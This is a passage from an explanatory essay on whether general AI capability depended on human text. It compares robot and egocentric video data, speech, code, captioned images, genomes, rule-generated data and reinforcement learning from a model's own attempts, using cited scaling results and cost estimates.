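If the friction coefficient in the simulator is 0.5, squeezing the glass with 3.2 newtons supports 3.2 newtons of weight, and the robot learns that this squeeze is enough. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the same squeeze supports less than 2.6 newtons and the glass falls. Real friction also changes constantly with tiny variations in the surfaces, so no single coefficient stays accurate for long.

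In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how far simulators are from reality. They filmed about 1,560 trials of simple physical events with motion-capture cameras, including balls bouncing, cloth being flung and foam being squashed. They then entered the materials' measured properties into three widely used simulators. No simulator was accurate on all 14 kinds of event they compared. The errors were largest for sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids, all of which are common in a kitchen or laundry room. Wang and colleagues left the other settings at their defaults, so an expert could probably do better by tuning a simulator for one task. They also tested six video models, which often produced the right general motion but the wrong acceleration or timing.

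Online video is varied, but it doesn't record movements as data a robot can use, so they have to be inferred. OpenAI did this for Minecraft, where a player has only a few buttons. But a hand moves in three dimensions, and software that tracks it in ordinary two-dimensional video makes errors large enough to spoil a grasp. Goldberg doesn't expect an accurate solution in the foreseeable future.

Working robots avoid all these problems because they record real objects and their own motor commands while earning money. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages. That is far more than the one year in the largest teleoperated dataset, but nearly all of it is about packages. General-purpose robots would record more varied work, but they don't exist yet.

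### Recording people instead of robots

Since Goldberg's essay, developers have gathered far more hours of data, mostly by collecting it without robots. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a robot model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings. People made the recordings in homes, shops and factories, and outdoors, while holding grippers like the ones on a robot's arm. Cameras recorded the scene, and the system recorded how the grippers moved. Because the person holds the same kind of tool that the robot will use, developers don't have to guess what each finger did.

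Other companies record bare hands. A person does a task while wearing a camera on their head, and the resulting egocentric video shows roughly what a robot's camera would see. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Nvidia has collected a million hours of such video, with head and hand tracking, in a dataset called Human-1M, and released a tenth of it in November 2026. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August that it had trained its robot model, Dyna-2, on more than a million hours of egocentric video, with no robot data at that stage of training. *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* (Paxton, 2026) reports that the robotics company Lightwheel has also released 100,000 hours.

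A year has 8,766 hours, so these figures are easy to compare with Goldberg's.

| Recordings | Hours | Years | Who or what was moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of | About 8,800 | 1 | Robots |
| Xiaomi's own robot recordings | 7,200 | 0.8 | Robots |
| Ambi's sorting machines | About 190,000 | 22 | Robots |
| Xiaomi's handheld recordings | 100,000 | 11 | People holding grippers |
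| Human-1M, released part | 100,000 | 11 | People |
| Human-1M, all of it | 1 million | 114 | People |
| Dyna-2's training data | Over 1 million | Over 114 | People |
| Goldberg's target | 877 million | 100,000 | (Time to read and view a model's training data) |

Measured this way, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to less than 900-fold in little more than a year. But if we count only data from real robots, it has hardly changed. *HumanNet* (2026) mentions a model called LingBot that trained on 20,000 hours of it, which is only 2.3 years.

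Human video leaves out some of what a robot needs. O'Shei points out that it doesn't record how much force each joint applies, what the hand feels, or the limits of a particular robot's wrist. Hand tracking provides a path for the robot's gripper to follow, but not how hard to squeeze. Developers therefore still train these models on some robot data afterwards. Xiaomi used about 10,000 hours of recordings at this stage, most of them from robots.

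### What an hour costs

The new recordings are cheaper than teleoperation, but they aren't free like web pages were. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) reports estimates from an unnamed industry expert in China of about 100 yuan an hour for filming and 500 to 700 yuan for preparing the footage. Preparation can include calculating how the camera and hands moved and describing what the person was doing. The person wearing the camera gets little of this money. One man in China earned 20 yuan an hour for recording his household chores.

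At 600 to 800 yuan an hour, and about seven yuan to the dollar, a million hours would cost roughly $85 million to $115 million. Goldberg's 877 million hours would cost $75 billion to $100 billion. The largest AI companies might be able to afford a million hours for an experiment.

Automation should lower the price. Xiaomi used a model that understands images and text to describe what changed in each short clip, and labelled all 100,000 hours in about two weeks. Resale could also spread the cost, but buyers often specify the lighting, background and movements they want and insist on exclusive rights, so a supplier may have to film the same chore again for the next customer. The free releases from Nvidia and Lightwheel are the closest thing robotics has to Common Crawl.

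Demand for robot training data is growing nonetheless. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that Memories.ai, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, pays gig workers to film themselves and says its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

### Hours of reading and hours of movement

Goldberg's comparison treats an hour of reading and an hour of movement as equal. A person can read 15,000 words in an hour, on subjects as different as the causes of a war and the chemistry of bread, whereas someone folding towels for an hour learns mostly about towels and learns most of that in the first few minutes. Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, told Patel that robot recordings take up an enormous number of bytes but probably contain comparatively little information, because each moment is so similar to the one before.

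By other measures, the gap is smaller. If a second of video is equivalent to 30 tokens of text, as Epoch AI assumes, an hour is equivalent to 108,000 tokens, nearly six times as many as a person reads in that time. A million hours would then be about 1/144 of Llama 3.1's training data. In 2025, Levine preferred to compare Physical Intelligence's recordings with the datasets used to train models on images and text together, and put the difference at 10 to 100 times. That same year, Goldberg published a figure of 100,000, based on a calculation by one of Levine's colleagues.

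Some hours of recorded movement are much more useful than others, so their total number is a poor measure of a dataset's value unless we also know how varied they are. In one of *HumanNet*'s tests, 1,000 hours of egocentric video prepared a model for robot work about as well as 100 hours of robot recordings, and slightly better on some groups of tasks. *HumanScale* (2026), by contrast, found that human video could outperform robot data hour for hour, which it attributes to the wider range of objects, skills and places in the human recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) also reports that variety helps independently of the number of hours. Xiaomi's paper says that teleoperated data tends to repeat a few tasks in a few settings.

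### Does more data make better robots?

The shortage matters only if robots improve when they get more data, and there is now good evidence that they do. *HumanScale* trained models on between 100 and 5,000 hours of egocentric video, then on robot data, and measured how well they predicted the robot's movements. The loss followed

loss = *a* − *b* × ln(hours)

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Every doubling of the hours lowers the loss by the same amount, 0.69 × *b*, so going from 500,000 hours to a million helps no more than going from 1,000 to 2,000. The formula accounted for 94% of the variation on unfamiliar tasks and 86% on familiar ones. It can't hold forever, since the loss would eventually fall below zero.

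*EgoScale* (2026) found an even closer fit to the same kind of formula between 1,000 and 20,000 hours, explaining 99.8% of the variation. But its loss measures how well a model predicts people's hand movements, not how well it controls a robot. The finished system's success rate with a robotic hand was 54% higher than without pretraining on human video. Its training also included an intermediate stage with matched recordings of people and robots, so human video alone may not account for the whole gain, as EconoTimes cautions.

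Xiaomi ran a clearer test. It used about 20,000 hours of its handheld recordings, because training on all 100,000 hours several times over would have taken too much computation. It trained separate models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of those 20,000 hours, then gave every model the same robot training. Robots then had to tidy shoes, pack bags, organise a table and clear a sofa in places they had never seen. Without the handheld recordings, the model succeeded 26% of the time. Training on an eighth of the recordings raised this to 53%, and training on all of them raised it to 75%. Going from half the recordings to all of them added 6 percentage points. Larger models also did better, with success rising from 61% at 2.6 billion weights to 79% at 10.5 billion.

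*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar experiment with egocentric video. The researchers kept the robot data, simulated data and number of training steps fixed, and raised the amount of human video from zero to 7,831 hours in four equal increases. Success on four tasks requiring dexterity rose with each increase, although with 20 trials per task the individual gains are fairly uncertain.

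Dyna's test covers by far the widest range, from 1,000 to a million hours. The newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the average success rates on 14 tasks after the same follow-up training on robots.

| Hours of human video | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the robot failed every time until it had been trained on a million hours of video, and then it succeeded 90% of the time. This jump resembles the sudden appearance of arithmetic in language models, but a result on a single task could be a fluke. Dyna ran and scored the tests itself and has not released the model or the data, though most tasks in a separate set of tests come from a public dataset that others could use.

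Dyna's results improved by an average of 11 percentage points with every tenfold increase in video. If that continued, reaching 90% would take more than 2,000 times as much video, or over 2 billion hours, more than Goldberg's target. This is a crude extrapolation from four data points, and larger models or more robot practice could make it much too pessimistic. But it suggests that a million hours is still early on the curve.

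### What robots borrow from language models

Most of these robots built on existing models. Levine explained to Patel that Physical Intelligence's π0 model began as Gemma, a language model that Google gives away. The developers added a part that processes images and another that produces movements. The language model provides knowledge that robot recordings rarely contain. It can infer what might happen to someone who walks past a "slippery floor" sign without the robot having to fall first. Levine considers the ability to use such prior knowledge the main benefit of recent AI for robotics.

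Xiaomi's experiment gives a rough idea of the limits of that knowledge. The version that scored 26% started from Qwen3-VL, a model trained on text and images, and received the same robot training as the others. It failed every attempt at shoe tidying. With 20,000 hours of handheld recordings added to the training, the model succeeded on 75% of attempts. Qwen3-VL's knowledge of what a shoe is and where it belongs hadn't taught the model how to pick one up. Xiaomi didn't test a version without Qwen3-VL, so the results don't show how much the knowledge from text helped.

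*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) also reports that models starting from language and images follow unfamiliar instructions well but perform unfamiliar movements poorly. The paper's DreamZero model instead starts from a video generator and predicts the coming frames and the robot's actions together. Dyna switched to this approach between its first model and Dyna-2. When each model worked for a customer without extra training there, 87% of Dyna-2's work passed the quality check, compared with 46% of the first model's.

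So a robot doesn't have to be built on a language model, and for movement a video model may be a better foundation. This weakens any claim that text is the best starting point for every skill. But video generators are usually trained on captioned clips, and a language model wrote the captions for Veo 3, so a robot built on a video model would usually still depend partly on text.

A leading general model may now be trained on robot data as well as text. The robotics researcher Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra on first-person recordings and recordings of teleoperated robots, and that the model can therefore control robots on basic tasks without further training.

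OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not confirm Vedder's account of the training data. It credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and it begins by listing the model's strengths as computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. The *ICLWorld* results loosely fit the second half of Vedder's statement, since GPT-6 Astra completed about a fifth of the simulated robot tasks it was given. But a model could do that without training on robot recordings, so these results do not confirm Vedder's account either.

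### Was the gap ever the right measure?

Levine thinks nobody knows how much data a finished robot needs, and that it is more useful to ask how much a robot needs before people will pay for its work. From then on the robot collects data as it works, much as people produced the web while doing other things. Goldberg also wants useful robots to generate the data, and proposes putting them to work sooner by combining learning with conventional engineering. The two disagree mainly about how soon robots will be useful enough for this. In 2025 Levine hoped to see robots doing something people wanted within a year or two, and guessed that they could run a household by 2030.

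Patel raised a difficulty that matters more for general capability. People collect robot data on purpose, so it should produce fewer of the unplanned abilities that language models gained from internet text. Levine replied that unplanned abilities also come from combining familiar skills. One of his company's laundry robots accidentally picked up two T-shirts, started folding one and put the other back in the bin, though nobody had set out to teach it to do that. He expects many more such combinations with enough variety.

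The strongest evidence for this view comes from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, which describes a model trained "from the ground up on physical experience" in homes, warehouses, factories and elsewhere. The robot succeeded on average 59% of the time across ten tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after a single 3-to-12-second demonstration and with no change to the model's weights. A few minutes of examples and ten updates to the weights raised this to 83%. Generalist AI had not trained the model to learn from examples in its input, just as OpenAI had not trained GPT-3 to do so.

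One explanation Generalist AI offers is that physical activity comes in clusters, as words do. In Chan and colleagues' experiments with handwritten characters, clustering led networks to learn from examples. If this explanation is right, networks could also learn this ability from other kinds of data, and text was only the first kind that anyone had enough of.

Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, called the idea that recordings of people will prepare robots for any environment "just very unproven". GEN-1.5's tasks are short and simple, and its breadth is limited to movements. A model can't learn about law or politics from recordings of people opening jars unless someone in them talks about those subjects.

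## Was any other source as rich ever available?

Developers could also have turned to speech, computer code, captioned pictures, DNA or data generated from simple rules. Five tests help to compare these with text:

- Volume: is there as much of it as the 300 billion tokens that OpenAI used for GPT-3?
- Price: what does each example cost to collect and prepare?
- Breadth: how many subjects does it cover?
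- Reasoning: does it record how people got from one thought to the next?
- Ease of prediction: can a model lower its loss by learning things that matter, or does it have to get through a mass of irrelevant detail first?

The tests are biased towards text because they come from explanations of why text worked. A source that failed several of them might still have produced general capability in a way nobody has thought of.

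### Speech

Speech carries the same language as writing, so training a model only on recordings comes closest to testing whether AI needed writing or just language. People talk enough to supply the training data, but hardly anyone records it. In 2007, Mehl and colleagues found that American students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If everyone alive talks that much, people produce about 160 trillion tokens of speech a day, ten times Llama 3.1's training data.

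Recordings also take a model many more steps to process than the same words in text. *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a second of conversation is about four text tokens but 80 steps in the audio format it uses, or about 20 times as many.

Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They trained more than 50 models on speech alone and compared them with text models. One test asked which of two sentences was grammatical. Scores rose in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.066 for text, but only 0.021 for speech. To match the improvement that a text model gets from ten times the computation, a speech model therefore needs

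10^(0.066 ÷ 0.021) ≈ 1,400 times the computation

The equivalent figure is about 500 for choosing the sensible ending to a short story and 36 for choosing the ending that stays on topic. Cuervo and Marxer conclude that speech models could match text models in principle, but the cost might be prohibitive. By their formula, the gap also keeps growing, because matching each further tenfold increase for text would require another 1,400-fold increase for speech.

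Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple think these figures may be too high, because Cuervo and Marxer kept the same training settings at every scale. But Apple's own attempt did not close the gap. The team trained a model with 16 billion weights on tens of millions of hours of conversation. At four tokens a second, 20 million hours contain 288 billion tokens, almost as many as GPT-3's training data. The model produces emotional conversations between several speakers in several languages, but it can't stay coherent for long. It even had some help from text, since it used part of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had trained on transcribed recordings. The team compares the language skills of recent speech-only models to those of a three- or four-year-old, and concludes that training larger ones is impractical unless somebody finds a better way to represent speech or adds text.

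*Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?* (2024) gives the best explanation of what goes wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues converted the same collection of audiobooks into several forms and trained a separate model with 1.1 billion weights on each. The first three columns show how often each model picked the real word over a made-up one, the grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one, and the story ending that fitted over one that didn't. Guessing gives 50%. The last column shows how poorly a separate language model predicted their continuations, measured by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average loss in bits. Lower perplexity is better.

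| Form of the audiobooks | Real words | Grammar | Story endings | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text, in pieces of words | 85.1% | 74.9% | 73.6% | 51 |
| Symbols for speech sounds, grouped into pieces | 85.0% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 59 |
| Symbols for speech sounds, one at a time | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 69 |
| The same symbols, repeated for as long as each sound lasts | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% | 130 |
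| Tokens computed from the audio | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 313 |

Replacing spelling with symbols for sounds made little difference, so letters themselves don't seem essential. Adding the length of each sound made the model worse at grammar and story endings. With tokens taken from the audio itself, the model could barely distinguish real words from invented ones. The sound of a word changes with the speaker's voice, accent and mood, while its spelling stays the same, so a model working from audio has to learn which sounds are the same word before it can learn anything else.

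These results favour Rothschild's account over Levine's. All five models learned from the same books, which record the same human thoughts, and differed only in how compactly the books were recorded. Levine could reply that a much larger speech model might still catch up. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary conversation teaches as much as prose, because audiobooks are writing read aloud.

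Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026), in *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, show how much a little text can help. They further trained versions of a small text model on 10,000 hours of speech, on the transcripts, or on both. The perplexity of the models' continuations was about 187 with speech alone, 53 with both and 30 with transcripts alone. A different speech-only model also reached 53, but it had about 16 times as many weights and was trained on about 24 times as much speech. It had also started from a text model.

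Most developers have therefore brought text back in. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, switched between speech and text within a sentence and found that their models used extra computation much better than speech-only ones. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) describes models trained on 500 billion tokens of mixed speech and text. In October 2026, *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* described speech-only models as still limited on tasks that depend on what the words mean.

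### Code and captioned pictures

Computer code does well on most of the tests. The Stack v2, an open collection from 2024, holds about 900 billion tokens after filtering, three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3. Code was nearly free, it spells out every step, and a computer can run it to check whether it works.

Code can also teach a model to program without much help from other writing. When OpenAI trained its programming model Codex in 2021, starting from GPT-3 made training faster but gave no better final results than starting from random weights. But code is also written text. Programmers name things in ordinary words and explain their work in comments. The Codex test described each task in English, and a model trained only on code could follow those descriptions because it had learned English from the code. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) also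 points out that comments and variable names carry the meanings of natural language.

Captioned pictures depend on writing too. OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. CLIP has one network for pictures and another for captions, and each produces a list of numbers. Training took 32,768 pairs at a time and made the lists for each true pair more alike and the lists for mismatched pairs less alike. Picking the right caption for a picture out of 32,768 gives at most

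log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits

and picking the right picture for a caption gives at most another 15. One pass through all the pairs provides no more than 12 billion bits, as many as about 4 billion tokens of text at 3 bits each. That is little more than 1% of GPT-3's training data.

CLIP used those bits well enough to sort pictures into categories by comparing them with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It was right about 76% of the time on ImageNet, as good as a standard network trained on more than a million of ImageNet's labelled pictures.

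A network can learn to recognise things from pictures alone, and captions mainly supply the names. In 2025 Fan and colleagues at Meta trained networks on 2 billion web images without captions. When connected to a language model, these networks answered picture questions roughly as well as a CLIP-style network, which learns from captioned images. Networks also learn little from captions about how things relate to one another. In 2022 Yuksekgonul and colleagues found CLIP only slightly better than chance at choosing between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Most captions only identify what is in a picture, so they contain very little reasoning to learn.

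### Genomes

DNA is already a sequence of symbols, and there is a lot of it. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes a model trained to predict the next letter in 9 trillion letters of DNA. The letters come from more than 128,000 genomes, according to *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025). DNA has four letters, so each one carries at most 2 bits, and 9 trillion carry at most as many bits as about 6 trillion tokens of text.

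Very little of human DNA is predictable. Good compression programs shorten it only from 2 bits a letter to about 1.6, because random mutations have left much of it without a pattern. Such programs can shorten English text by three quarters or more.

Evo 2 still learned useful biology. Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a good predictor should give a low probability to a sequence that contains one. By comparing probabilities, Evo 2 can estimate which changes to BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, are dangerous, without having been given labelled examples. It can also write new sequences as long as a bacterium's genome. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* warns that many tests of these sequences may only measure how well the model has memorised similar genomes. The article also objected that nobody had tried Evo 2's genomes in living cells. In September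 2025, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute partly answered that objection by using Evo models to design about 300 genomes for a simple virus that infects bacteria, 16 of which worked.

Evo 2 can't explain any of this, since DNA contains no descriptions of diseases, law or cookery. But in 2025 Breslow and colleagues tested it on small puzzles written in DNA letters and found that, like GPT-3, it could work out a rule from examples in its input, and did better with more examples. This is further evidence that learning from examples doesn't require training on text, although knowing about the world might.

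### Records of games, weather and markets

The chess site Lichess publishes the records of more than 6 billion games for free. At about 80 moves per game, they contain at least 480 billion moves, more than the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind took 10 million of these games, had a chess program evaluate the positions, and trained a transformer to play at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The model can only play chess, because the records cover only chess and contain the players' moves without their reasons.

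Scientific instruments produce even more data. DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on 39 years of global weather records, and in 2023 the model beat a leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures compared. But each instrument records only specific quantities, such as air pressure, and Epoch AI notes that astronomical and other scientific data have not proved useful for training language models.

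Stock prices respond to wars, harvests and elections, so they may have the breadth that weather records lack. But they fail the last test because traders who find a pattern that predicts tomorrow's price buy or sell today until the pattern disappears. The remaining price movements are close to noise, and a price doesn't show which of many events moved it.

### Messages and company records

Private text meets every requirement except that it costs too much to obtain. It covers more of daily life than the web does, and there is more of it than public text. Company records should show especially well how people make decisions, because they include the plan, the argument about it and what happened next.

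Privacy and rivalry between platforms keep private messages out of most developers' reach. For years, the best-known public collection of business email came from the energy company Enron, and it was public only because American regulators published it after investigating the company. It holds around 200 million tokens, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's training data. A platform can train on its own users' messages, as Google did for Smart Compose, a 2018 feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. But Google had to make sure the feature wouldn't suggest one user's secrets to another. Private messages are also text, so they would be an alternative only to the web.

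### Data from simple rules

A computer can generate patterns without any people or instruments. A cellular automaton, for example, is a grid of cells that all change together, each following a rule based on its own value and those of its neighbours. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values each, and a tiny neural network with random weights as the rule. Every sequence has a new rule, so a model can predict the next grid only by working out the rule from the earlier grids.

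Lee and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. The models' perplexity on new text was up to 6% lower than that of models trained without the patterns, and they reached a given perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Training first on the patterns also worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. The researchers suspect that models learn from text mainly through its structure, not its meaning. They hope that developers will eventually train models mostly on generated data and add a small, carefully chosen amount of text.

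A 6% lower perplexity saves only log₂(1/0.94), or 0.09 bits per token, and even this may not be a real advantage. Stern and colleagues repeated one of the experiments and got a similar gain of 5.4%. They then changed the size of the random numbers used to initialize the model's token representations. This improved the model trained only on text by 9.0%, and the automata no longer helped.

They also ran a fairer comparison, in which they fixed the total amount of computation and used between 1% and 10% of it for training on generated data and the rest for training on text. The resulting models never predicted new text better than models trained only on text, even when the text was limited to 100 million tokens and had to be repeated. The same was true when the generated data was the nested brackets that Hu and colleagues had found so helpful.

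Stern and colleagues found that adding generated data, without reducing the computation used for text, helped only when text was very scarce. The benefit was clear at 50 million and 100 million tokens of text, about as much language as a child hears, but had disappeared by a billion. This suggests that models learn something useful about sequences from the generated patterns, but would learn it anyway from more text. The largest model tested had fewer than a billion weights, so the experiments don't rule out a benefit for larger ones.

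Data generated from random rules cannot teach facts about the world, however much the method improves. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, about 600 random numbers define each rule and another 144 set the starting grid. None of these numbers depends on anything outside the computer, so a model trained on the results could not learn from them that Paris is in France or that people dislike being lied to.

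### The sources compared

The ratings in this table are judgements, and the ones for robot data reflect how much it has grown since 2025.

| Source | Volume | Price | Breadth | Reasoning | Ease of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Hundreds of trillions of tokens | Almost nothing until recently | Nearly everything people discuss | A lot | High |
| Speech | Vast, but mostly unrecorded | Low for online recordings | Nearly as wide as text | A lot | Low until transcribed |
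| Code | About a trillion tokens | Almost nothing | Mainly software | A lot, of one kind | High |
| Captioned pictures | Billions of pairs | Almost nothing | Visible things | Very little | Medium |
| Video | Probably more than text | Cheap to copy, expensive to process | The visible world | Mostly in the speech | Low |
| Robot data and first-person recordings | Over a million hours | Around $100 an hour | Physical tasks | Very little | Medium |
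| Simulated environments | Unlimited | Computing and design | Whatever the designers include | Only what agents discover | Varies, and scores carry few bits |
| Genomes | Trillions of letters | Free to copy | Biology | None | Low |
| Game records | Hundreds of billions of moves | Almost nothing | One game at a time | Moves without reasons | High |
| Scientific and market records | Enormous | From free to expensive | Narrow | None | From high to almost none |
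| Private messages and company records | Quadrillions of tokens | Rarely for sale | Very wide | A lot | High |
| Rule-generated data | Unlimited | Computing only | Nothing about the world | None | Adjustable |

### If text had been scarce

Suppose microphones and cameras had spread as they did, but only a little writing had reached computers, perhaps a billion tokens, or 8,000 novels. Could something other than text have led to general capability first?

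Speech is the best candidate, because software can turn it into text. UNESCO has estimated that the world has about 44,000 radio stations, which together broadcast some 386 million hours a year. If one hour in twenty were new talk, a year of radio would provide 19 million hours of speech, close to the 21 million that GPT-3's training data would fill if read aloud. In 2020 Facebook's wav2vec 2.0 learned to transcribe clear speech from 53,000 hours of recordings, of which people had transcribed only ten minutes. It got about one word in 20 wrong. It needed a language model trained on books to choose between similar-sounding words, but a billion tokens would have been enough to train one. A developer could therefore have transcribed the world's radio and trained a model on the transcripts.

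A model trained on transcribed speech would probably have arrived some years after GPT-3, since people would first have had to record and transcribe the speech. Its training data would have included plenty of interviews, sermons and football commentary but little mathematics. It would still have learned by predicting text.

The case for a source without language is more speculative. Evo 2 can learn from examples in its input, and so can the robot model GEN-1.5. V-JEPA learned from video that objects don't vanish, and DeepMind's AdA picked up new tasks in a simulated world about as fast as people. Nobody has spent as much on any of these as developers now spend on text. If text had not worked so well so early, the money and the best researchers would have gone elsewhere, and those researchers might have found a method that nobody has needed to look for.

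The leading laboratories' early work on games and robots produced only narrow systems. Later attempts with far more data, including Apple's speech model and Tong and colleagues' video training, have also fallen short.

A model trained without words might learn to cook, drive and look after a child if it had enough video and robot data. But no amount of spending on such data would be likely to teach it contract law, the causes of the First World War or the proof that there are infinitely many primes, because people keep such knowledge almost entirely in words and symbols. A physically skilled AI could perhaps have come first in a world with little text, but an AI that could answer questions on most academic subjects would have had to learn those subjects from language.

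## Does AI still depend on human text once it learns from its own attempts?

Until 2024, developers used almost all of a language model's training computation for predicting text. They now use much of it for reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. So general capability may be able to grow without human text, even if it needed that text to begin with.

### Where the computation goes now

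The leading companies rarely say how they divide their computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the evidence is piecemeal. In June 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small compared with pretraining. Ord cites a chart that xAI showed a month later at the launch of its model Grok 4, suggesting that the two stages had used about equal amounts of computation. In October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. The coding company Cursor has since disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more computation in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Vedder makes the most recent general claim, that most training computation now goes into reinforcement learning, but takes it from another source and gives no percentage.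 The public evidence therefore doesn't support an estimate more precise than "about half or more".

These shares cover only the final training run, which Epoch AI found to be a small part of research computing at all three companies it examined. They are also a poor guide to where a model's knowledge comes from. A long episode scored pass or fail provides at most one bit of information, so reinforcement learning could make up half of a model's training while nearly everything the model knows still comes from text.

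The training text has also changed, because models now write some of it. Models wrote 40% of the tokens used to train Microsoft's Phi-4 in 2024, and another 15% came from web pages that models had rewritten. Phi-4 is an extreme case, but models also wrote 30% of the large web dataset that Nvidia released the same year (1.9 trillion of 6.3 trillion tokens). The largest American developers don't publish comparable figures.

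### The era of experience

The best-known case for moving beyond human text is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They accept that text produced the breadth that game-playing agents lacked. But they think that when the field turned to text, it lost an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself, as AlphaZero had done in chess.

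In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that developers have already used up, or soon will, most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and that new theorems and inventions are by definition missing from existing text. They also argue that any fixed method of generating more data will stop being useful as the model improves. An agent that learns from the results of its own actions avoids this problem because its data become harder as it improves. Its actions could be scored using measurements such as a user's heart rate, a student's exam results or the strength of a new material, so the agent could find strategies that a human judge would have scored poorly.

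Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger of relying on text by imagining a model trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago. It might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits. People moved from such explanations to quantum mechanics by running experiments. Silver and Sutton think that a system without such contact with the world would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

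Sutton is harsher about language models elsewhere. Patel, who interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, summarizes his argument that language models can't learn on the job, so a new kind of system that learns continuously will make them obsolete. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models first succeeded because they could absorb the whole internet, and are now limited because the internet is finite. He calls generating artificial training data "a big mistake". His former student Khurram Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. To generate the right training data, somebody would first have to understand how such a drone should fly, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

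Investors are now paying to test these ideas. Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. Silver has left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round.

### What experience starts from

Andrej Karpathy replied, in his own interview with Patel, that animals don't start from nothing either. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, and it can't have learned that by trial and error. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model the kind of head start that evolution gives a zebra. In another episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still a good way to build an industrial economy. He expects Sutton to be right eventually, but about systems that language models will help to build.

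The most famous experiment in learning from experience fits Karpathy's account. In January 2025 DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that received no worked examples of reasoning after pretraining. Instead, a program rewarded right answers and a required layout. The model's score on AIME, the school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it began to write longer answers and review its work. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's work as a success for self-generated data. However, the "Zero" refers only to the missing examples. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that it already stopped to reconsider its work in some answers.

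A smaller experiment shows how much this background matters. In 2025 Gandhi and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning to train two models of about 3 billion weights, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon bad approaches, while Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when the researchers trained it on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, even if the answers in the examples were wrong.

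Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. They write that it started from about 100,000 proofs by people and generated 100 million more. But DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2025 that the underlying network had also learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical writing. Most of its practice problems came from machine-translating about a million human-written problems into a formal language.

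A model can also invent its own questions. In a 2025 project called Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues had one model write short programs and then predict what they would do, while a computer ran the programs to get the true answers. The model earned a reward for each question it set, based on how often it then answered correctly:

reward for a question = 1 − success rate

The model got no reward for questions it always or never solved, so it had to look for ones that were hard but possible. Without practising on any human-written problems, it did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as similar models that had practised on tens of thousands of them. But it started as a Qwen model already pretrained on trillions of tokens, so it still depended on human text.

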